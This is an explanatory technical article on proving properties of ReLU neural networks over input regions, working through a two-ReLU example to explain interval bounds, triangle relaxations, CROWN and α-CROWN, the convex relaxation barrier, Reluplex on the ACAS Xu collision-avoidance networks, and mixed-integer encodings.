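# Verifying ReLU networks over input regions, compared with building the property into the network

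## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network on a region?

Verifying a neural network means using a computer to prove that the trained network satisfies a stated rule for every input in a given set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases, which training adjusts until the function fits a finite collection of examples. In use, the network will receive inputs that were not in that collection. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wanted proofs because of this gap, since even a slight change in an input can make a network give a wrong output. Makers of aircraft software already rely on proofs of this sort for ordinary code. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe one tool that checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms. No tool for neural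 networks is as mature, but one common family of networks has a structure that makes exact proofs possible.

### The network, the region and the property

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies the vector h from the previous layer by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, giving a vector of pre-activations z = Wh + b. The layer then applies an activation function to every entry of z. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its output is a weighted sum plus a constant. Without any ReLUs, the whole network would be a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant), because composing affine functions gives another affine function.

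Two inputs and two ReLUs are enough for an example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Let both inputs range over [−1, 1]. This square is the region, the set of inputs on which the property must hold. The property is the rule being checked, in this example f ≤ 2.5, and a counterexample is any point in the square where f exceeds 2.5. Regions are usually boxes like this one or, more generally, convex polytopes, which are bounded sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

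If g = 2.5 − f, the property holds exactly when the minimum of g over the region is at least zero. Any linear inequality on the outputs can be rewritten this way, and a property that requires several inequalities to hold needs one minimum for each. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that the inequality can be merged into the network by combining its coefficients with the weights of the last layer. In the example, this changes the two output weights from 1 to −1 and adds a bias of 2.5 to the output. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, then only has to decide whether one output can go below zero.

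*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest in which each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification describes a counterexample, meaning an input that violates the property. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that the tool found such an input and the property is false, while "unsat" means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

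### Output limits, local robustness and monotonicity

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, give a practical example. Their networks estimate the remaining useful life of aircraft parts such as bearings, so that mechanics can replace parts when needed rather than on a fixed date. The input is a window of sensor readings, with 400 to 800 numbers in the contest's version.

The simplest property to verify for such a network is an output limit, which requires the predicted life to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. The example property f ≤ 2.5 is an output limit.

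A classifier is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same for every input within a given distance, say for every version of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount ε. The region is then a box around the photograph. The network gives each class a score and answers with the highest, so the property is a set of linear inequalities in which the correct class's score minus each other class's score must stay positive. With 100 classes there are 99 such differences, and the minimum of each over the box must be positive. The bearing networks output a number instead of a class, so the natural requirement for them is that the estimate should not change much. Ladner and colleagues list versions in which between 2 and 16 of the readings vary, by 5% to 40%.

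Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output (or never raises it, depending on the direction wanted). For example, if stronger vibration is a sign of wear, it should not lengthen a bearing's predicted life. The contest's bearing properties require this only around a given set of readings. The output at those readings is a known constant, so one copy of the network is enough. Checking monotonicity over all inputs means comparing the outputs at two inputs, x and x′, that can both vary. This is usually done by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one larger ReLU network whose input is the pair. The larger network's output is f(x′) − f(x), its region contains the pairs in which x′ is the larger, and the question is again whether the minimum output over the region is at least zero. The contest's older file format could not express several uses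 of one network, but a new version released in 2026 can.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

A test evaluates the network at one point. If the property fails there, it does not hold throughout the region, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that the property holds even at a neighboring point.

Testing individual points can easily miss a violation. If the stated limit in the example were 1.999 instead of 2.5, the property would be false, since f(1, 0) = 2, but the points that violate it would form a sliver along the right-hand edge of the square with about one four-thousandth of its area. A thousand random tests would have about a 78% chance of all missing it. Following the slope of f uphill does better from some starting points but fails from others, because f is flat in the quarter of the square where both ReLUs output zero. Checking the corners of the square works here, but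 in general the worst point need not be a corner, and there can be far too many corners to check. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a box with 3,072 dimensions and 2 to the power 3,072 corners. The number of points in a grid also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, an objection to sampling that *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) also raises. Even a fine grid does not prove the property without a separate guarantee of how little the output can change between neighbouring points.

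In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid counterexamples in 26 small networks, whose inputs had only 10 to 75 numbers. They trained each network to misclassify ten chosen points and to be robust everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most favors a wrong answer, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. They also ran a second suite of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the team measured it, the hidden points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly, inside regions that extended 0.2 or 0.5 units in each direction. Because these networks are artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such counterexamples, but it does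 show that a long and competent search can miss one that exists.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

Proof is possible because a ReLU has only two modes. When its pre-activation is positive, the ReLU is on and outputs that value unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern of an input specifies which ReLUs are on and which are off.

For a fixed pattern, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so each layer is affine, and the whole network's output on input x is Tx + t for some matrix T and vector t. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit formulas for T and t in terms of the weights. The pre-activations are also affine functions of x, so the pattern's conditions, which require each pre-activation to be either at least zero or at most zero, are linear inequalities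 in x. The inputs that satisfy them form a convex set with flat sides, called a linear region. Neighbouring linear regions share a border where some pre-activation is exactly zero, and their affine formulas agree there.

Minimizing an affine function subject to linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. One can therefore verify a property by solving one linear program for each pattern and keeping the smallest minimum.

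In the example there are two ReLUs and so four patterns. Take the one in which ReLU(x1 + x2) is on and ReLU(x1 − x2) is off. The conditions are x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Together with the limits of the square they leave the upper triangle, with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). On it f is simply x1 + x2. An affine function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, and the three corners give 0, 2 and 0. The other patterns work the same way, and the square falls into four triangles that meet in the middle:

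| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Corners of the linear region | f on it | Largest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of f is 2, so the minimum of g = 2.5 − f is 0.5, and the property holds by that margin. This result covers every point of the square, which no finite number of tests can do.

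The table also shows whether other properties hold. The function f is monotone in x1, meaning that it never decreases as x1 grows, because its rate of change in x1 is 2, 1, 1 or 0 depending on the triangle. It is not monotone in x2, because raising x2 from −1 to 0 with x1 held at 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. A classifier that answers "yes" where f is at least 1 is locally robust around the input (0.8, 0). Every point within 0.2 of that input in each coordinate lies in the first triangle, so f = 2·x1 is at least 1.2 there and the answer stays "yes".

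Some patterns never occur. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) uses the same two hidden ReLUs and adds a third in a second layer, with pre-activation f − 1. Three ReLUs could have eight patterns, but only seven occur, because f is 0 when the first two are off, so the third must be off too. The third ReLU's border, the line where f = 1, bends wherever it crosses from one of the four triangles into the next, because f has a different formula on each side.

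*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) sets out several competing definitions of "linear region", some of which merge neighbouring sets when the network has the same affine formula on both. Keeping one region per activation pattern, as Huchette and colleagues do, is convenient for verification because every region is then convex and gives one linear program.

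Some tools go through the patterns more or less one by one. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which verifies the stability of systems containing ReLU networks, lists the regions layer by layer, with each layer subdividing the previous layer's regions, and checks them in parallel. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns, so most verifiers try hard to avoid listing them all.

### Sound, complete and unstable

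A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, which Urban and Miné treat as a requirement of every formal method. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Going through all the patterns is both sound and complete because there are finitely many of them, each linear program has an exact answer, and if any minimum is below zero, the point where it occurs is a counterexample.

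Completeness is the part that tools give up for speed. A fast method may compute only a lower bound on the minimum of g. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. If the bound is negative, nothing follows, because the true minimum may be higher. A sound tool that could show only f ≤ 3 would have to leave the property f ≤ 2.5 undecided, even though it is true. (A tool that answered "unknown" to everything would be perfectly sound, and useless.)

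Soundness is harder to do without, though SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 contest, did. It samples the region, improves the most extreme points it has found, and answers "unsat" if the range of outputs contains no violation. This is very thorough testing, but the range it finds lies inside the true range and may be too narrow, so its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

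Before any heavy computation, a verifier usually computes a lower and an upper bound for every ReLU's pre-activation over the region. If the lower bound is above zero, the ReLU is on throughout the region. If the upper bound is zero or less, it is off throughout. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and the search doesn't have to consider both states. Otherwise, it is unstable. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines "unstable" by the bounds rather than by the ReLU's actual behavior, so loose bounds can leave a ReLU classed as unstable even if it stays on, or stays off, for every input in the region.

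How hard a network is to verify depends on the region as well as the network. On the full square, both ReLUs of the example are unstable, because their inputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2. On the small box around (0.8, 0), each input ranges from 0.4 to 1.2, so both ReLUs are stable, only one activation pattern is possible, and one linear program completes the proof.

### Guaranteeing the property in advance

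Verification checks a trained network without changing it. The alternative is to choose an architecture that has the property by construction, whatever weights training produces. Balestriero and LeCun's method, for example, adjusts the biases of each layer so that no ReLU switches inside a chosen convex region. The network is then affine on that region throughout training, so no verifier has to search the region for a second activation pattern. But this restricts what the network can learn there, and someone has to invent a suitable architecture for each kind of property. A verifier accepts any property that fits the form above, but it may run for a very long time and then return a counterexample. The two approaches should therefore be compared on how much computation they need, how they affect accuracy, and which properties they can handle.

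## How can a network's output be bounded quickly, and what do the bounds lose?

Most verifiers first compute a quick lower bound on g, which is sometimes enough to prove the property without searching through activation patterns. The bound comes from a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can take on the region and perhaps some others. The minimum over this larger set is never above the true minimum, so the bound is sound. The same methods give the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each ReLU's pre-activation.

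### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest relaxation keeps one interval for every number in the network. Suppose the inputs of an affine layer z = Wh + b have intervals with midpoints μ and half-widths r. The pre-activations then have midpoints and half-widths

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval but still adds to its width. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of [l, u] gives the exact interval of its outputs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost of the whole computation at about two ordinary passes through the network.

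In the example, both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1. Each pre-activation therefore has half-width 1 + 1 = 2 and lies in [−2, 2], each ReLU outputs something in [0, 2], and f lies in [0, 4]. The bound f ≤ 4 is correct but does not prove f ≤ 2.5. It is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that the two pre-activations depend on the same inputs. For f to reach 4, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to equal 2, which requires x1 = 2, outside the square.

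Some of this loss is easy to avoid. Suppose a network has two outputs, f and f − 1. Their difference is always 1, but their separate intervals, [0, 4] and [−1, 3], allow any difference from −3 to 5. Gowal and colleagues merge the property into the last layer before computing any bounds. The weights of the two outputs then cancel, and the bound on the difference is exactly 1. No similar method exists for correlations between hidden layers, and the intervals of a deep network often grow too wide to be useful.

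### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps the link between a ReLU's input z and its output y. If z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three corners, given by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A stable ReLU needs no relaxation. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation leaves only linear constraints, so a verifier can minimize g by solving one linear program instead of one for each activation pattern.

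Both ReLUs in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2,

and hence f ≤ 3. This is also sound, and it also fails to prove f ≤ 2.5. The whole improvement over intervals comes from the cancellation of x2. Bounding each line separately would give 2 + 2 = 4 again.

### Backward linear bounds

To build the triangles, a verifier needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and solving a separate linear program for each of these bounds is slow. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a faster method that uses only substitution. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) points out that DeepPoly, which other researchers published in 2019, is mathematically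 identical to CROWN. CROWN replaces the triangle's two lower limits with a single line, y ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. It then computes a lower bound on g in four steps.

1. Write g as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, g = c·y + d.
2. Replace each unstable y by one of its lines. If its coefficient in c is positive, a small y makes g small, so the lower line αz is the safe choice. If the coefficient is negative, a large y makes g small, so the upper line is needed. Stable ReLUs become z or 0 exactly.
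3. Substitute z = Wh + b. The result is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs h, and it never exceeds g.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, choosing lines by the signs of the new coefficients, until only the network's input remains.

The result is a linear lower bound, g ≥ a·x + d′. On a box with centre x0 and half-width ε, the minimum of the right-hand side is a·x0 + d′ − ε(|a1| + |a2| + …), so the last step needs no solver. Swapping the two lines in step 2 gives an upper bound instead.

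In the example, g = 2.5 − y1 − y2. Both coefficients are negative, so we replace both ReLUs with their upper lines, which gives g ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1. The minimum over the square is −0.5, which again gives f ≤ 3. Substitution matches the linear program's bound here, but in general its bound can be looser because it uses only one lower line for each ReLU.

CROWN obtains l and u by running the same procedure on each pre-activation as if it were the output, starting from the first layer, so looseness in one layer carries over to the next. Suppose a third ReLU takes f − 1 as its pre-activation, so its true maximum output is 1. Interval bounds put f − 1 in [−1, 3], while backward bounds can put it in [−1, 2]. After substituting f ≤ x1 + 2, the upper line drawn from the first range bounds the third ReLU's output by 2.25, and the line from the second range bounds it by 2.

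Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Their certified distances were up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that required the upper and lower lines to have the same slope.

### What α-CROWN optimises

The choice of lower slope can greatly affect how tight the bound is. If both ReLUs in the example use the same α, the lower bound on f is α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2αx1, whose minimum over the square is −2α. Slope 1 gives f ≥ −2, and slope 0 gives f ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepPoly's usual rule, which picks whichever of 0 or 1 leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. In the example the two areas are equal, so the rule does not determine which slope to use.

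α-CROWN, a method from Xu and colleagues, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to make the minimum of the lower bound over the region as high as possible. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time without risk of a false proof. The steps run well on graphics processors, and Xu and colleagues report that bounding this way can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

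α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than the linear program. For fixed l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, and α-CROWN can improve all of them together. In the example, changing the slope from 1 to 0 raises the lower bound on f − 1 from −3 to −1, which lowers the third ReLU's upper line at z = 0 from 1.2 to about 0.67. A linear program cannot make this adjustment, because its constraints would no longer be linear if l and u were variables. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, optimises intermediate and final bounds jointly in this way, as Ladner and colleagues report, and adds a search.

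### What zonotopes keep

A zonotope records shared dependence by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of symbols e1, e2 and so on, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Different quantities may use the same symbols. In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the pre-activations are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Their sum is 2e1, which lies in [−2, 2], whereas intervals would give [−4, 4] for the sum.

Some verifiers bound an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and add a new symbol for the position between them. In the example, the bounds are z/2 ≤ y ≤ z/2 + 1, so f lies between x1 and x1 + 2, and therefore between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches the triangle's, but the lower bound is worse than the 0 that intervals gave, because the lower line must go below zero to stay parallel to the upper one. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang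 and colleagues (2019) place several verifiers in this family, including DeepZ and Fast-Lin, and attribute the better results of CROWN and DeepPoly to their freedom to use lines with different slopes.

Shared symbols help most when one unknown affects many inputs. Le and colleagues verified a network that reconstructs images from a radio signal. An uncertain phase rotates all the received radio symbols by the same angle. They described this rotation by two numbers rather than giving every coordinate its own interval, which would let each radio symbol rotate independently. For their large network, this reduced the median certified bound on reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27.

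### The convex relaxation barrier

For a single ReLU with its input in [l, u], the triangle is the best convex relaxation because it is the convex hull of the graph. Salman and colleagues proved that a large class of bounding methods can do no better than a linear program built from these triangles. The class includes methods that work on the dual, a companion optimization problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. Even α-CROWN, which improves its bounds jointly, cannot beat a linear program that uses the tightest l and u obtainable from triangles.

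To find out whether the ceiling matters in practice, they computed it by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron to get the tightest possible l and u, and then solving the final program for the output. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

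The table gives results for a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies for some change of up to ε in each pixel. An attack gives a lower limit on this share. The other columns give upper limits from an exact solver stopped after an hour, the best possible triangle relaxation, and a fast backward bound.

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle relaxation | Fast backward bound |
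|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the computation lowered the upper bound on robust error by only about ten percentage points, to 61.59%. The exact solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.37%, so the relaxation accounts for at least 27 points of the remaining bound. The bound in the last row is much lower because that network was trained to minimize a relaxed bound, which produces networks that the relaxation can bound more tightly.

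Salman and colleagues measured certified distances on ten images from each dataset. For digit classifiers trained ordinarily or on adversarial examples, the smallest change that produced a successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times the largest distance they could certify. For the colour photographs, the factor was 1.5 to 2. Part of this gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller changes that would have succeeded, so the gap does not directly measure the relaxation's error.

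### Relating inputs and neurons to each other

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a bound can lose precision. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the possible pre-activations in a larger, simpler set, and functional loss comes from using poor linear bounds on that set. The paper shows that all of α-CROWN's loss is geometric, because at each layer its best linear function has the same minimum over the box of pre-activations as the weighted sum of ReLUs it replaces.

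In the example, as x1 and x2 range over the square, the pair (z1, z2) ranges over a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] has twice the diamond's area. The loss arises because linear bounds that hold on the whole box must allow for its corner (2, 2), where both ReLUs output 2, even though no input in the square reaches that corner.

One remedy is to relate a single ReLU to all its inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier this way, while still relaxing each neuron separately. In the example, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1 imply ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, and similarly ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives f ≤ 2, which proves the property. The triangle cannot express the first inequality, because 1 + x2 is not a function of z1 alone.

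Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that involve several ReLUs of a layer at once. In the example, one such constraint is y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1. It holds at the four corners of the diamond and, because a sum of ReLUs is convex, everywhere between them. It excludes the impossible corner (2, 2), where the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. Substituting the inputs gives f ≤ x1 + 1, so again f ≤ 2.

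Joint constraints on groups of neurons take a lot of computation for a large layer, because the number of possible groups grows quickly and each group needs a convex hull in more dimensions than a single neuron does. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes using a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons for joint constraints and bounding the others individually.

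Geometric loss is worse when the region is a ball, which limits the total Euclidean change to the input rather than the change to each pixel. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, a factor of about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. SDP-CROWN cuts the box down with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. Most weight matrices tilt the ellipsoid, though, and enclosing the tilted shape in an aligned one loses precision again. A later method from the same group, by Chiu and colleagues, keeps the tilted ellipsoid itself as a constraint. On five classifiers of digits and photographs that were not specially trained to have small Lipschitz constants, it raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over previous methods.

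### What can a relaxation bound exactly?

A relaxation that gives a poor bound on one network might give a better bound on another that computes the same function. Several theorems therefore concern whether any network for a given task has tight bounds under a given relaxation.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with labels −1, +1 and −1. The network's output must have the right sign at every distance below 1 from each point. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but no feedforward ReLU network allows interval bounds to prove it for all those distances. By continuity, the output must be 0 at both −1 and 1. They prove that if a network has the same output at two points, the computed bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. So for some interval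 strictly between −1 and 1, the bounds include 0 and cannot prove that the output is positive.

This theorem depends on requiring verification at every distance up to 1. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded closed domain and any positive error, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that its interval bounds on every box are within that error of the function's true minimum and maximum. So some network can be verified with intervals out to a distance of 0.99. The limit is stricter for networks with only one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly +1 or −1 at each point. They show that, for any radius r between 0 and 1, if there are at least ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 points (nine for r = 0.5), intervals cannot prove any such network robust at that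 radius.

Baader and colleagues extended the question to tighter relaxations. They call an analysis precise for a network if its bounds equal the network's true range on every box, and they asked which continuous piecewise-linear functions can be computed by some finite ReLU network with a precise analysis. The table gives their results, except for the last entry for multi-neuron relaxations, which follows from later work described below. "Open" means the answer was unknown in 2023. DeepPoly here uses the same lower slope, 0 or 1, for every unstable ReLU.

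| Relaxation | All monotone functions of one input | All convex functions of one input | All functions of one input | max(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The failure on max(x1, x2) is surprising because the function never decreases in either input, so its exact range on any box follows from its values at two corners. The usual network for it is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and on the unit square the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Choosing a different finite ReLU network does not avoid the problem. Near a suitable point on the diagonal x1 = x2, every ReLU in any such network for max either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Baader and colleagues show that the network can be reduced to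 the usual one there without loosening its triangle bounds, so those bounds are also inexact on some small box.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that a relaxation relating the ReLU to both inputs gives an exact bound here. On the unit square, it implies ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, so max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1, its true maximum. The same relaxation is exact on any other box, because max is an affine function of the two inputs and this one ReLU output.

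Joint constraints can also give arbitrarily loose bounds. Mao and colleagues consider the strongest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of each layer's behavior with all its neurons together. They prove that, for every convex input polytope with more than one point and every error T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the relaxation's bound. In their example, the first layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| from the first layer's output (u1, u2). The true minimum is 1, but any convex set that contains both reachable pairs also contains the midpoint, where the value is 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as desired.

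A relaxation that treats several consecutive layers together can still be inexact, even if it covers a fixed fraction of the network's depth, such as 99%, because inserting enough layers that copy their input separates the two parts of the construction again. Only a relaxation that spans the whole network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and have checked all their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

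Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any network and one given polytope, an equivalent network exists on which the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction clips the output to its true range. They contrast this with the impossibility result for triangles, but that result requires exactness on every box at once. On a single region, clipping makes even intervals exact. In the example, 2 − ReLU(2 − f) equals f throughout the square, and intervals bound it by 2. But writing down the clipped network requires knowing the maximum of f, so clipping does not help a verifier find that maximum. For a network as it stands, they conclude that a complete verifier can use convex relaxations only as a subroutine, for instance to bound the separate cases after splitting the problem.

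## How does a verifier reach a definite answer?

To reach a definite answer, a verifier must either consider each unstable ReLU's on and off states separately or show that its state cannot affect the verdict. Complete methods try to rule out many combinations of states at once. In the example, the triangle relaxation proves only f ≤ 3 on the square, so a verifier that relies on it has to split the problem into cases to prove f ≤ 2.5.

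### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts from trial values for all the variables and adjusts them until every linear constraint holds or it finds one that cannot be satisfied. A ReLU is not a linear constraint, so Reluplex represents it by two variables, its pre-activation z and its output y, and at first allows y to differ from max(0, z). Reluplex searches for a counterexample, and the property holds if it can show there is none.

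Reluplex first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. It then picks a ReLU for which y differs from max(0, z), changes y or z to remove the difference, and uses simplex again to fix any linear constraint this broke. Once it has adjusted the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. In each case the ReLU becomes a linear constraint.

In the example, a counterexample to f ≤ 2.5 must have y1 + y2 > 2.5. Simplex might return x1 = x2 = 0 with y1 = 2 and y2 = 0.6, which satisfies the linear constraints although both ReLUs should output 0. Raising z1 to 2 repairs the first ReLU and moves the input to (1, 1), but z2 is 0 there, so the second ReLU is still wrong. Raising z2 to 0.6 forces z1 down to 1.4 or less, which breaks the first ReLU again. Because the property is true, no repair can succeed, and Reluplex eventually has to split on a ReLU.

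Many ReLUs never need a split because Reluplex also tightens the bounds on the variables as it goes. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed the states of all the others. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which splits caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, Reluplex can undo the last three at once instead of trying their other halves.

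### The ACAS Xu networks

The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and the developers worried that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory for it. They replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score determines which advice is given.

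Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, seven of which appear below.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
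| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

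The other three properties each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved them in 5.5 to 50 hours.

The counterexample to the last property in the table revealed a real mismatch between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this mismatch, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the property was stricter than the system required.

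The size of the region had a large effect on run time. For one input point, Reluplex needed about four hours to prove that the advice stays the same when each coordinate changes by up to 0.1, but only six seconds for changes of up to 0.01. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness over all inputs at once, using two copies of the network, but succeeded only for small networks.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three of eight simple queries about these networks in a second each, but did not solve the other five within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

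### Mixed-integer programming

An optimisation program like Gurobi can do much better if it receives tighter constraints. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and described the ReLU by four inequalities:

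y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. In each case the remaining upper limit on y has no effect, because z lies between l and u. So a records whether the ReLU is on, and the constraints describe the network exactly.

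A solver usually begins by letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then describe the triangle relaxation. If the resulting bound does not settle the question, the solver fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1 and solves the problem again.

Any valid l and u give the same exact answer, but the choice can greatly change the amount of work. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 give f ≤ 3 before any splitting. If the bounds on each pre-activation were −10 and 10 instead, the solver would start from f ≤ 11. Tight bounds also show that some ReLUs are stable, and these need no variable a.

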